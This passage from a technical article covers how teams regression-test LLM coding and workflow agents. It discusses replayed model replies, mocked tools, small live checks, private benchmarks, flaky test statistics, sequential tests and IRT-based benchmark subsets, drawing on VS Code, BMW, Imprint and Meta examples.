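If the developer rewords the system prompt instead, the lookup in step 2 finds nothing. On the developer's machine, the test calls the model and saves the new reply. In CI, the pull request fails until someone records the missing replies. It also fails if the scores have changed and the commit doesn't include the new baseline, which lets reviewers see which tests got better or worse. Gemini CLI's integration tests, by contrast, can keep replaying old responses after a prompt edit and still pass.

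The table applies this to five invented changes.

| Change | Lookup | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The parser drops the last line of an edit | Reply found | Fail: the file is incomplete |
| The loop stops after one tool call | First reply found, the rest never requested | Fail: the second edit is missing |
| The file-reading tool starts adding line numbers | First reply found, second missing | Needs a fresh call |
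| Somebody rewords a sentence in the system prompt | Reply missing | Needs a fresh call |
| The provider updates the model under the same name | Reply found | Pass, whatever the new model would do |

Replay therefore tests parsing, tool handling and loop logic well. It can't show how a model reacts to new wording, but the cache makes that gap visible because new wording requires a new recording. The case in the last row is more dangerous because nothing in the repository has changed and the test still passes.

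If every prompt contains the reworded sentence, every recorded reply becomes useless and must be recorded again. A suite of 100 tests with three model calls each, run ten times, would need 3,000 new calls. The new scores also vary by chance. A test with a true success rate of 70% passes exactly seven runs out of ten only 27% of the time, so its baseline will usually change even if the edit had no effect. A reviewer should look for a shift across many tests before attributing the change to the edit.

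Only members of the VS Code team may record replies. If an outside contributor's pull request includes recorded replies, it fails, and a team member has to delete them and record new ones. The guide gives no reason, but it may be that anyone can edit a saved reply by hand to make a failing test pass. The rule means outside contributors can't finish a change to a prompt without the team's help.

### Scripted replies at BMW

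A recorded reply can only test situations that came up during recording. For a rare one, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, a developer can write a reply by hand, called a mock. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) at BMW and Amazon Web Services combine mocked model replies with traces and assertions. Each trace logs one turn, with an entry for each model call, tool call and use of memory. An assertion compares an entry with what the developer expected and fails the test if they differ.

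The first case study is a prototype agent that helps drivers with their cars. In one test, a customer, John Doe, gives a new phone number. The test passes if the trace contains a call that looks up the customer and another that saves the new number. The test doesn't check the agent's wording, so the developers can reuse it in another language by translating Doe's message.

A second test mixes scripted and live replies. In the scripted opening, the agent offers a diagnosis, looks up the car and the customer, and reports that everything is fine. The customer then asks for winter tires, and a live model has to find an appointment and book it. Because the opening is scripted, the team doesn't have to get a live model to reach that point.

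In this test, the call to `get_vehicle_status` is scripted, so finding it in the trace shows only that the harness ran the tool and that the tool returned the right data. The live model makes the call to `book_appointment`, so checking it does test the agent. But the test expects the booking reason to be "install winter tires". If the comparison is exact, an agent that books the right appointment but writes "winter tire change" will fail.

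The second case study is an agent that helps engineers find the cause of failures in cloud systems. One of its tests requires the agent to consult the system's architecture before it reads the logs. The order matters here, as it does for the refund agent's identity check, because several Amazon services return similar error messages and an agent that starts with the logs can easily suspect the wrong service.

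Another test mocks the tools but calls the real model. The tools return data from a system in which somebody has removed or changed a network access rule, and the agent has to identify that as the cause. This way, the team doesn't have to set up a cloud account and break it. Unlike replaying model replies, this tests how the model reacts to the prompt.

Kohl and colleagues state in their abstract that these methods reduce testing costs, but they did not measure any savings. They call their evaluation qualitative and say that stronger evidence would need a large study comparing development with and without such tests. The percentages they cite, such as a 40% cut in automation costs, come from earlier research on ordinary software. A mocked reply is probably cheaper than a real one, since it arrives at once and uses no tokens, but it is unknown whether this outweighs the time developers spend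 writing and updating scripts.

They do report test coverage for the driver agent, whose tests run 135 of the 136 statements in its code. That figure doesn't cover the prompt. A team could reach it using only mocked replies, without learning whether a real model follows the prompt's instructions.

A mock can also hide bugs that a real model would expose. Kasper (2026), in *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, reports that Gemini models break if the conversation history contains a tool call without its result. VS Code's harness summarizes long histories to shorten them, and a bug in that step could plausibly leave such a call behind. A mock would still return its scripted reply. A cache that looks up the whole prompt would find no match for the changed history, so the test would call the real model and might expose the bug.

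### A file that contains HELLO

The VS Code team's smallest live test is called say_hello. The agent starts in an empty workspace with the instruction "Add HELLO to HELLO.txt", and two assertions check that the file exists and has the right content. The team runs this test before every benchmark suite to confirm that the harness still works with the model, which replay can't do because it never contacts the model.

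VS Code's *What 50,000 Runs of a 5-Line Eval Taught Us* (2026) covers 50,974 of these runs, with 30 models over six months. Every model passed most of the time, but the amount of work varied widely. One model created the file with a single tool call in all of its passing runs, while five never did. The task needs about 50 output tokens, but the models' averages ranged from 55 to 3,676, with the highest from a model sold as a "mini" version.

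A pass rate doesn't show any of this. If an edit to the system prompt made the agent search the empty workspace before every task, users would wait longer and pay more, but say_hello would still pass. The VS Code team therefore recommends recording the sequence of tool calls as well as their number. The sequence "plan, list directory, search files, create file" shows where the extra work came from, while a count of four does not.

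The team doesn't tune its harness to this one task. Planning is wasted on a five-character file but can prevent serious mistakes in a 30-step job, so an edit that improves say_hello could easily make the agent worse at real work.

### VSC-Bench

To test agents on real work, the team built VSC-Bench, a private suite of tasks from the editor. Kasper says the team does not rely on public benchmarks because models have memorized some of the answers and the tasks are too narrow. VSC-Bench covers conversations with several turns, work in the terminal and browser, custom versions of the agent, and coding in TypeScript, Python, C++ and other languages. It also covers tools that users connect through MCP, a common standard for giving agents access to outside programs.

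Each task has its own container, so every trial starts from the same state. The test program launches VS Code, opens the workspace and sends the agent one or more prompts. The agent works with the editor's real tools, and the graders then evaluate the run, including how the agent used those tools. Kasper lists four measures: whether the solution is correct, how much effort the agent needed, how many tokens it used and how long it took.

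The suite has to cover many combinations of model and harness. Claude models edit files with one tool and GPT models with another, and even successive Claude versions get different system prompts. An edit to one model's prompt may need a benchmark run only on that model. A change to the shared loop could affect every model the editor offers, so testing it thoroughly costs several times as much.

In May 2026 Kasper published a chart of 40 VSC-Bench runs over eight configurations, each pairing a model with a reasoning setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The chart plots the share of tasks resolved against the median number of tokens. The highest setting, xhigh, used more tokens than the next highest, high, but resolved slightly fewer tasks. Kasper suggests that xhigh may be past the point where extra thinking helps.

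The evidence that xhigh is worse is thin. If the runs were evenly divided, each configuration had five. Single runs on SWE-bench Verified can differ by several points through chance alone, and averaging five runs cuts that variation by only a little more than half, so a slight deficit could well disappear in a repeat. But the chart is good enough to show that the extra tokens bring no clear gain, which is sufficient reason for the team not to make xhigh the default.

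A change of harness should also disrupt VSC-Bench less than it disrupts the cache. VS Code has had two harnesses, its own built-in one and one that it shares with Copilot's command-line tool. Cornelißen (2026), in *VS Code schaltet Local Harness im Februar ab*, reports that the shared harness became the default for new sessions in version 1.143 and that Microsoft will remove the built-in one in February 2027. A recorded reply works only while the harness produces the same prompt, so a different harness needs new recordings. A benchmark task consists mainly of a workspace, the user's prompts and some checks, so a team can run the same task on both harnesses and compare them.

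### From a label to a report

Kasper writes that the team wants benchmark numbers before it merges any change that could affect the agent's behavior, such as an edit to a system prompt or a core tool. Somebody requests them by adding the label `~requires-eval-assessment` to the pull request, and the rest of the process is automatic.

| Step | What happens | What appears on the pull request |
|---|---|---|
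| Build | A server builds the code as it would be after the merge, and tries once more if the build fails | "queued 1 of 2" |
| Publish | A second process publishes the result as a numbered test version of the agent | "queued 2 of 2" |
| Request | The same process opens an issue that asks for a benchmark of exactly that version | Nothing new |
| Report | The evaluation system, evald, runs the benchmark and writes an analysis | A link to the analysis |

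Building the merged code matters because two changes that are harmless separately can still conflict. The version number identifies the state of the code that each score measures, so if the author pushes another commit after the run, the score no longer applies to what the team will merge.

The analysis can be more useful than a score. The sample Kasper shows includes terminal logs, a comparison by task and a proposed fix, which should save a reviewer much of the work of reading transcripts. However, the analysis stays in a private repository and the public pull request gets only the link, so an outside contributor may know that a report on the change exists but be unable to read it.

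Kasper mentions no score that a pull request has to reach. The reviewer can use the benchmark results to weigh two lost tasks against a large saving in tokens. A fixed threshold would make that tradeoff difficult, but it would also make it harder for reviewers to excuse a poor result.

### Who decides on the slow run

A person can judge when to run a benchmark better than Gemini CLI's filter, which goes by folder. A developer who remembered the network timeout of March 2026 would know to request a run if somebody edited that setting again, and could skip the benchmark for a corrected typo in a prompt, which would trigger a full run under the filter.

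Benchmarks run on request will tend to miss the regressions that nobody suspected, because people request them for changes they are worried about. The developer who cut the refund agent's prompt to one page probably expected no change in behavior and would have had little reason to add a label.

Time pressure makes it more tempting to leave the label off. *How VS Code Builds with AI* (Boggan, 2026) describes the editor's move from monthly to weekly releases after ten years. A benchmark that delays a merge by a day takes up much more of a week than of a month, and the team has less time before each release to notice faults through its own daily use of the editor. But a weekly schedule also gets fixes to users sooner.

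Requesting benchmark runs with a label doesn't help detect damage that builds up slowly. If ten edits each lower the success rate by half a point, a run on any one of them is unlikely to detect the drop. The team would see the five-point loss only by comparing the current agent with one from weeks before. Scheduled runs on the main branch allow that comparison, and they also cover changes merged without a label.

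Without such runs, a team can't tell whether it is choosing the right changes to test, because it has scores only for the ones it chose. It could benchmark a random sample of the rest, but the sample would have to be large. If 20 unlabeled changes show no regressions, the true regression rate could still be as high as 14%.

The recorded replies could be used to automate part of the decision. If every lookup succeeds, the harness has sent the model the same prompts as before in all of those tests, and any new fault in them must come from how the harness handles the replies. If a reply is missing, some prompt has changed. A script could then add the label automatically, and a person could remove it if the change only fixed a typo. Forgetting to remove the label would lead to one unnecessary benchmark run, whereas forgetting to add it now can let a regression through.

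## An internal company agent whose tests could not block a merge

Imprint, which runs co-branded credit card programs, ran whole-workflow tests on every pull request to an agent it had built for internal use, whereas VS Code's team runs its benchmark on request. Will Larson describes Imprint's project in *Building internal agents*, a series of blog posts from around the start of 2026. The tests were useful, but their results varied too much for the team to let them block a merge.

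### Simulations on every pull request

Imprint's CI already ran a linter, type checks and unit tests. According to Larson's post on testing, *Building an internal agent*, these all worked well, but none ran a workflow from start to finish. A badly written prompt can make a workflow fail even when every part of the harness works correctly.

Larson had led Imprint's adoption of Sierra's customer support product and borrowed its testing method. Sierra's end-to-end tests, which it calls simulations, each have an opening prompt, some facts about the situation and criteria for success. Every tool has a mock version that returns fixed or locally generated data. An LLM judge grades criteria such as whether a reply was friendly. Code checks the rest by looking for tags that the agent's program attached to the conversation, such as "login-successful". Imprint's workflows consist mostly of prompts,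 with little code that could attach tags, so Imprint's tests check which tools the agent called instead. *Simulation-Maxxing* (Rajpal and Gupta, 2026) describes a similar method at the bank Nubank, which tries changes on simulated customers and mock tools before it experiments on real ones.

Larson found the results clear when every test passed or every test failed, but most runs had a mix of passes and failures. Larson blames this partly on sloppy test prompts and mock data. If an agent words its search of the company's documents differently each time, a mock that recognizes only one wording will return nothing for the others, and the test will fail even though the agent did nothing wrong. Close tuning had made Imprint's customer-support tests pass almost every time, and Larson expects it would help here too. For now, the team treats the results as "directionally relevant context".

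### Thirty tests that each pass 95% of the time

Larson doesn't give the number of tests or their pass rates, but an example shows how such results can arise. Suppose a suite has 30 independent tests, and each passes 95% of the time when nothing is wrong. All 30 then pass in 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, of runs. In most other runs, one to three tests fail. All 30 would almost never fail at once by chance, so if they do, the cause is probably something they share, such as the harness or the model provider.

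If a pull request damages one workflow so that its test passes only half the time, at least one test fails in 89% of runs, compared with 79% before the change. A failed run is therefore almost as likely without the damage as with it, and developers would soon learn to ignore the result. Fixing this would take a lot of tuning, because each test would have to pass about 99.8% of the time for the whole suite to pass in 95% of runs.

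The team could instead block a merge only when many tests fail in the same run. In the healthy suite, six or more tests fail in about one run in 300. If a change lowered every test's pass rate to 80%, a gate set at six failures would block it 57% of the time. But this gate would almost never catch damage to a single workflow.

### Retrying until a test passes

Larson suspects, with some embarrassment, that the team will have to retry failed tests and accept any that pass "at least once in three tries". In a 2016 post, Google described a similar option for ordinary software, in which a test marked as flaky reports a failure only after failing three times in a row. Google warned that this leads developers to ignore flakiness in their own tests, and that a broken 15-minute test takes 45 minutes to report a failure. A reader pointed out in the comments that software with a real bug can still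 pass four times out of five.

The table compares Larson's rule with stricter ones for the same 30 tests.

| Condition for each test to pass | Chance that all 30 healthy tests pass | Chance that a test passes after its true rate has fallen to 50% | Most agent runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success in one attempt | 21% | 50% | 30 |
| At least one success in three | 99.6% | 87.5% | 90 |
| At least two successes in three | 80% | 50% | 90 |
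| At least seven successes in ten | 97% | 17% | 300 |

Retries add fewer than two agent runs to a typical healthy run, because only failed tests run again. With retries, the healthy suite fails only 0.4% of the time, so a failure is much stronger evidence of a real problem. But the gate misses the damaged workflow seven times out of eight. The change that damaged it will probably merge, and the test will then fail on somebody else's pull request. Requiring seven successes in ten attempts would catch most such changes, but it would take up to ten runs per test instead of one.

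Larson's rule measures pass@3, but an employee who starts a workflow may need it to work the first time. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and scheduling problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro running in Claude Code solved only 14 of 107 tasks in all three runs but 47 at least once, and a gate with Larson's rule would have passed all 47.

### How much agents vary between runs

Other measurements suggest that Imprint's experience is common but depends on the model and the tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran 32 coding scenarios five times each with GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen because its results were likely to vary. Fifteen scenarios passed every time, one never passed, and 16 gave mixed results. *cua-speedrun* (2026) found much less variation when GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each. The model got full credit every time on 42 tasks, four times on two, and never on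 the other six. A gate built from the 42 reliable tasks would be much steadier than Imprint's.

A rule that every test must pass depends on individual results, which vary more than total scores. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents make programs run faster, the total score varied by 0.6 to 3.9 points (standard deviation) over three rounds, while the same agent's score on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in business software, the same model scored from 0 to 0.679 out of 1, although the environment started in the same state each time.

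Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, may not remove the variation. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores on SWE-bench Verified still varied at temperature 0. In one Django task, two runs produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check", which led to different tool calls, and only the "check" run solved the task. Lowering the temperature can also change how well the agent performs. One model's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a test at temperature 0 would have underestimated the agent that users get.

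Comparisons based on a few runs can mislead. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The typical variation between runs of one pairing was larger than the spread between the six averages. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

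However, three attempts reliably produced a better program when the researchers rejected attempts that broke the task's data rules and then kept the best of the rest. Retries can therefore be useful when there is a way to identify the good attempt. A test that allowed retries would be fair if Imprint's harness also checked its own results and retried failures when employees used it.

### How many trials a comparison needs

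To decide whether a new version is worse than the old one, a team can estimate the number of independent trials it needs per version:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the two versions' success rates. The value z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level, which means a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The value z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. These values make the first factor about 7.85.

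Detecting a drop in pass rate from 80% to 60% takes 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04, or about 80 trials per version. Detecting a drop from 80% to 77% takes 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.177) / 0.0009, or about 2,900. A suite of 30 tests would need about three runs of each version to detect the 20-point drop and nearly 100 to detect the three-point drop.

But a hundred runs of the same 30 tests are not 3,000 independent samples of the work that employees give the agent. Repeating one workflow shows how often the agent completes that workflow, but it provides no information about workflows that have no test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty. The variance of a suite's average score is

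(V + W/K) / n

where n is the number of tasks and K the number of trials per task. V measures how much success rates differ from task to task, and W measures how much results vary between trials of the same task. More trials reduce only W/K. If the team treats every trial as a new task, it will underestimate the uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, avoids this by keeping all the trials of a task together when it calculates the margin of error.

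The next table shows the smallest drop that 30 tests can detect with 80% power. The figures are based on an example from Miller in which success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and on an assumed correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' success rates across tasks.

| Trials of each test, per version | Smallest detectable drop across all similar work | Smallest detectable drop on these 30 tests |
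|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 points | 30 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 9 points |
| 100 | 15 points | 3 points |

These figures are rough. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the usual normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points. Still, the difference between the columns is large enough to affect how a team spends its money. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that a team interested only in a specific set of questions needs to measure just the variation between trials. That is often enough for a merge gate, which is meant to detect damage to workflows the team chose to test. More trials will improve such a gate, but the team will soon need more tests to find out whether the agent has become worse for employees in general.

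### Comparing versions task by task

The table also assumes a paired comparison, in which both versions run the same tests and the team compares the results task by task. Pairing removes much of the effect of varying task difficulty, because a task that is hard for the old version is usually hard for the new one too.

Suppose the old version passes 80 of 100 tasks and the new one passes 70. If the team compares only the totals, this is weak evidence of a regression, because two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about 10% of the time.

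Suppose the team compares individual tasks and finds that 14 stopped passing and four started to pass. McNemar's test applies the same reasoning as with the notification bundles: if the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only 3% of the time. The same totals could also come from 24 tasks that stopped passing and 14 that started, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 14% of the time.

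Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of results from a public leaderboard and found that the paired method reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' results, telling 80% from 77% takes about 1,470 tasks instead of 2,900. Kotawala also warns that three of five common formulas and calculators give only half the required number if the user applies the usual correction for pairing to their output.

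Pairing helps less with flaky tests, because it accounts for differences in task difficulty but not for random variation between runs. If a version passes a test half the time, two runs of that version will give different results half the time. The team should therefore run each task several times with each version and compare the average results.

### AgentAssay: three verdicts instead of two

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, March 2026), a technical report, proposes a third verdict for agent tests, "inconclusive". The team sets a minimum pass rate, runs the test several times and calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true rate in 95% of such experiments. The test passes if the whole interval is at or above the minimum, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise inconclusive. In a merge gate, a pass would let the change through, a failure would block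 it, and an inconclusive result would go to a person.

In Bhardwaj's example, the minimum success rate is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of trials. After 50 trials, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive, and it still is after 100. After 200 trials, the lower end of the interval is just above 85%, so the test passes.

Because this takes so many trials, the third verdict alone would not have solved Imprint's problem. Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 trials per test in CI. With 30 trials and a minimum pass rate of 85%, a test passes under the interval rule only if all 30 trials succeed. A test with a true pass rate of 95% does so about 21% of the time, so it would usually get the third verdict. That verdict would at least show the uncertainty, and the gate would not block a good change because of one unlucky run.

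### Stopping when the evidence is clear

Sequential tests reduce the number of trials by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every trial would raise the chance of a false alarm, so *AdapBench* (2026), a method for shortening software speed tests, uses statistics that remain valid however often somebody checks the results.

AgentAssay uses the sequential probability ratio test, a method that the statistician Abraham Wald published in the 1940s. Suppose a team wants to know whether a workflow still succeeds 90% of the time or has fallen to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of failing a healthy agent and a 10% risk of passing a damaged one. The test keeps a running total that starts at zero:

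- Each success subtracts 0.12, the logarithm of 0.9/0.8.
- Each failure adds 0.69, the logarithm of 0.2/0.1.
- At −2.25 or below, the workflow passes.
- At 2.89 or above, it fails.

Twenty straight successes are enough for a pass, and five straight failures are enough for a fail. One failure cancels about six successes, because a failure is much stronger evidence of damage than a success is against it. By the formulas in *AgentAssay*, the test needs about 54 trials on average if the true success rate is exactly 90% or 80%, compared with about 190 for a fixed-size test. (The report's worked example gives 52, 34 and 109, which don't follow from those formulas.) A workflow that succeeds 95% of the time would need about 30 trials. A suite of 30 such workflows would take around 900 agent runs for each pull request, still far too many for most teams.

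### What Bhardwaj's experiments measured

Bhardwaj tested AgentAssay with five models and three kinds of agent, in 7,605 trials that cost $227. The sequential test needed 22 trials, 78% fewer than the fixed test's 100. But the agents succeeded in every trial of this comparison, so the sequential test always stopped after 22. It would need more trials for agents that sometimes fail, so the reduction would usually be smaller.

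*AgentAssay* also turns each transcript into a behavioral fingerprint, a list of numbers that describes which tools the agent used, how many steps it took, how long its output was and what the run cost. It then tests whether the fingerprints of two versions differ. Like the tool-call sequences that VS Code's team recommends recording, these numbers can change while the pass rate stays the same.

Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints detected behavioral changes 86% of the time (79% elsewhere in the report), while pass/fail results detected them 0% of the time. The 0% means little because the pass rate never fell. Bhardwaj left experiments with deliberate regressions for a later version, so it is unclear how many of the fingerprint detections would have mattered to a user and how many were false alarms.

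The largest saving the report claims, 100%, comes from analyzing existing transcripts. A team can use this analysis to check whether past runs broke a rule, but not whether a new pull request has damaged the agent, because the changed agent has not run yet. Bhardwaj acknowledges that detecting a regression requires new runs of the changed version, although the team can reuse old transcripts for the baseline.

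The trials were also very short, averaging between 106 and 561 tokens depending on the model. A workflow with many tool calls would use far more. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so a single check of 50 tests with 100 trials each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Even with a 78% saving, it would cost at least $5,500.

### Fewer steps left to the model

If a team can't run the tests on every pull request, *AI vs CI* (Zilberfeld, 2026) recommends running them on a schedule and watching the trend. The team could also follow Gemini CLI and let only its most stable tests block a merge.

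Finally, Larson proposes changing the agent, and expects to move its more complex workflows from prompts into code. A program would then determine the next step and call the model only where needed. An ordinary unit test could check the order of the steps, as it can for a refund tool that requires an identity check. The team would still need repeated trials, but only for steps that depend on the model's judgment. The agent would be less flexible, because a program can handle only the situations its developers planned for.

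## An analytics agent and how much of a three-hour benchmark to run

A benchmark with hundreds of questions gives a steadier score than a few dozen workflow tests, but few developers will wait hours for it after every edit. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) measures how closely a team can estimate the full score by running only part of the benchmark. The paper reports work at Meta on an agent that answers questions about data and has tens of thousands of users a month.

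Internal analysts wrote the benchmark's 519 questions. An automatic grader passes or fails each answer, and a full run takes about three hours. She and Lin collected 574 past runs from a 52-day period and split them by date. They used the 287 from the first 28 days for calibration, which here mainly means learning how hard each question is, and the later 287 for testing. A random split would have let the methods learn from runs made after the one they had to predict, which no team can do in practice.

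The study needed no new agent runs. For each test run, She and Lin used a method to estimate the full pass rate from only some of the recorded verdicts, then measured how far the estimate was from the actual rate. They report the average of these differences in percentage points.

### Four ways to run fewer questions

Random sampling draws some of the questions and takes their pass rate as the estimate.

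Caching skips questions that passed or failed almost every time in the past seven days and reuses their usual verdicts. With a 5% threshold, for example, it skips a question that passed at least 95% or at most 5% of its trials in that period. Unlike a cached reply in VS Code's tests, a cached verdict replaces the question's whole run, so if an edit makes the agent fail a question with a cached pass, the score stays the same.

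A fixed subset contains the same questions every time. She and Lin sorted the benchmark by difficulty, cut it into roughly equal groups, and took the middle question of each group to represent the rest. In a subset of 100, each question represents about five.

Adaptive testing chooses each question based on the answers so far, as some computerized exams do. It usually gives a harder question after a pass and an easier one after a failure. To choose well, it needs a model of how the chance of a pass depends on both ability and difficulty.

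### Item response theory with three questions

Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, provides such a model. It places the people who take a test and the questions they answer on one scale. In She and Lin's study, each benchmark run takes the place of a student. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives every run an ability θ and every question a difficulty β. The chance of a pass is

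p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of passing is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher. A program can find the difficulties that best fit the passes and failures in past runs, so nobody has to rate the questions by hand.

A question is most useful for estimating an agent's ability when its result is hardest to predict. In the Rasch model, a question's information is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of passing it. This is highest (0.25) when p is 50%, and only about 0.01 when p is 99%.

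Suppose a benchmark has three questions. The agent must report last week's sign-ups in A, compare them by region in B, and explain why they fell in C. The method starts with a standard normal distribution for a new run's ability, θ, so its first estimate is the average, θ = 0. Each cell gives the chance of a pass, with the information in brackets.

| Question | Difficulty | At the start | After a pass on B | After a failure on B |
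|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | 88% (0.10) | 92% (0.07) | 84% (0.13) |
| B | 0.3 | 43% (0.24) | already asked | already asked |
| C | 1.5 | 18% (0.15) | 26% (0.19) | 14% (0.12) |

The method selects B first because B has the most information. If the agent passes, the ability estimate rises to about 0.46, and C becomes the better choice. If the agent fails, the estimate falls to about −0.34, and the method selects A.

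The pass rate on the chosen questions would be a poor estimate of the full score. The method selects questions that the agent has about an even chance of passing, so strong and weak agents would both score near 50%. She and Lin average the observed results with the predicted chances for the questions that did not run. After a pass on B, the estimate is (1 + 0.92 + 0.26) / 3, or 73%. After a failure, it is 33%. One answer moves the estimate by 40 points here, so a real test needs many more questions.

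She and Lin also tried a richer model that gives each run several abilities and lets each question depend on them to different degrees. For example, an agent might write good database queries but misread dates, and a single ability score would average the two skills.

### Errors at 50, 100 and 200 questions

The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Method | 50 questions | 100 questions | 200 questions |
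|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 4.41 | 2.94 | 1.79 |
| Fixed subset by difficulty | 3.28 | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| Adaptive, one ability | 6.46 | 2.92 | 1.37 |
| Adaptive, several abilities | 2.81 | 1.97 | 1.03 |
| Cached verdicts | no result | 7.36 (about 105 questions) | 4.62 (about 201 questions) |

The best adaptive method was off by 1.03 points on average after 200 questions (38.5% of the benchmark). Random sampling needed more than 300 questions to do as well. An error of about a point may be smaller than the chance variation that teams already accept between full runs.

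The fixed-subset row combines the subset's results with Rasch predictions for the other questions. A plain weighted average of the subset's results has errors at most 0.09 points higher, so a team could skip the predictions. She and Lin also built subsets by grouping questions with similar pass and fail histories. These did better at 50 and 100 questions, with errors of 2.77 and 2.46 points, but at 200 they were worse than random sampling.

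Adaptive testing depends heavily on its statistical model. When the model assumed a single ability and the test had 50 questions, it was worse than random sampling. Adaptive testing may also need results from many earlier agents. In *cua-speedrun*, with 32 tasks and only eight earlier agents to learn from, an IRT-based method was off by 8.08 points, compared with 5.08 for random selection within difficulty groups.

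Caching had by far the largest errors, probably because of rounding. At the loosest threshold, a question that passes 75% of the time counts as a certain pass. If the agent passes most questions, this raises the score of every run by a similar amount. That would also explain why, with about 39% of the benchmark executed, caching ranked the runs slightly more accurately than random sampling did, although its error was more than twice as large.

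Using transcripts as well as verdicts makes it possible to estimate an agent's score from even fewer tasks. Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, had a model summarize each transcript under six headings, such as how the agent found the relevant code. They then estimated a new agent's score from its similarity to agents with known scores. After one random SWE-bench Verified task, estimates using both transcripts and IRT were off by 8.1 points, compared with 12.7 for IRT alone and 13.9 for guessing the average of the earlier agents. After 20 tasks, adding transcripts reduced the error only from 4.8 to 4.3 points. The method can place a new agent roughly on a leaderboard, but it is less suitable for finding faults, since a broken agent may still approach tasks in much the same way as working ones.

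### Why the team deployed fixed subsets

The team chose the fixed subsets even though the best adaptive method was 0.37 points more accurate at 200 questions. The team's evaluation system runs questions in parallel, but adaptive testing can't choose the next question until the previous one has a verdict. If the system ran ten questions at a time, each question in a three-hour run would take about three and a half minutes, and running 200 in sequence would take more than 11 hours. Choosing ten questions at a time would avoid most of the delay, but the team would still have to write and maintain code to update the ability estimate during each run.

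With a fixed subset, developers also know the workload in advance and can compare two versions question by question. The team offers subsets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions, so developers can decide how much accuracy they need.

She and Lin then applied the subsets, without recalibrating, to 299 runs from five other agent families with different harnesses, tools and models. At 200 questions, the average error was 1.47 points, close to the 1.40 for the original agent and lower than the 1.86 for random sampling. The subsets beat random sampling at 11 of the 12 sizes tested. This suggests that much of a question's difficulty comes from the question itself and not from the agent answering it.

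The results were less consistent within families. In one family with 51 runs, the 200-question subset estimated scores better than random sampling but ranked the runs worse. Its rank correlation was 0.51, compared with 0.62 for random sampling, where 1 is a perfect match. A developer comparing two versions may care more about the ranking.

A team can build such a subset without hundreds of past runs. When She and Lin used only the 14 runs from the last day of the calibration period instead of all 287, the error at 200 questions was almost the same, at 1.41 points. They suggest that the agent was mature and changed little during the study. An old difficulty ranking could become misleading for an agent that changes faster, so they recommend recalibrating after major changes and occasionally running the full benchmark to check the estimates.

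### Three broken questions outside the subset

She and Lin measured errors in the total score and in the ranking of runs. They acknowledge that neither measurement shows how many regressions a gate based on a subset would miss or how many harmless changes it would block.

Suppose a developer changes the tool that retrieves data, and it stops returning account closing dates. Three of the 519 questions need those dates. The agent used to pass all three and now fails them, so the full pass rate falls by 0.58 points. If none of the three is in the 200-question subset, the estimate does not change, and if it was exact before the edit, it is now off by 0.58 points. That is still smaller than the best method's average error, even though every user who asks about closed accounts now gets a wrong answer.

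If the three questions are a random selection from the benchmark, a 200-question subset has a 23% chance of including none of them. That chance rises to 53% with 100 questions and 74% with 50. A fixed subset that leaves them out will do so in every run, whereas drawing a new random sample for each run would probably include at least one of them within a few runs.

Running the full benchmark solves only part of the problem, because a 0.58-point drop in the total score would probably fall within the gate's allowance for chance. The developer also has to check individual questions to see that the agent has started failing three it used to answer reliably.

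Adaptive testing makes this harder because it avoids questions that the agent nearly always passes, which are the ones that belong in a regression suite. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes a simpler rule with the same drawback, running only tasks that earlier agents passed 30% to 70% of the time. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks in the benchmarks tested and largely preserved the ranking of agents, which is the purpose of a leaderboard. In a merge gate, however, it would remove the tests whose failure is the clearest sign of damage. A subset spread over all difficulties keeps some of those tests.

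The average error is also a poor guide to the worst cases. Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, estimated the scores of coding agents from 10% of the tasks, drawn at random within groups that had passed equally often before. When the model or its settings changed, the typical error was about five points, but the largest error on any run was 9.6 points for a typical subset and 15.9 points for an unlucky one. In one extreme case, the agent passed all 12 selected tasks but only 43% of the full set. Choosing the tasks whose transcripts were closest to their group's average reduced the largest error to 8.6 points. Ayyad and colleagues point out that a developer acts on an estimate from a single subset, which can hide a real drop or lead them to roll back a good update.

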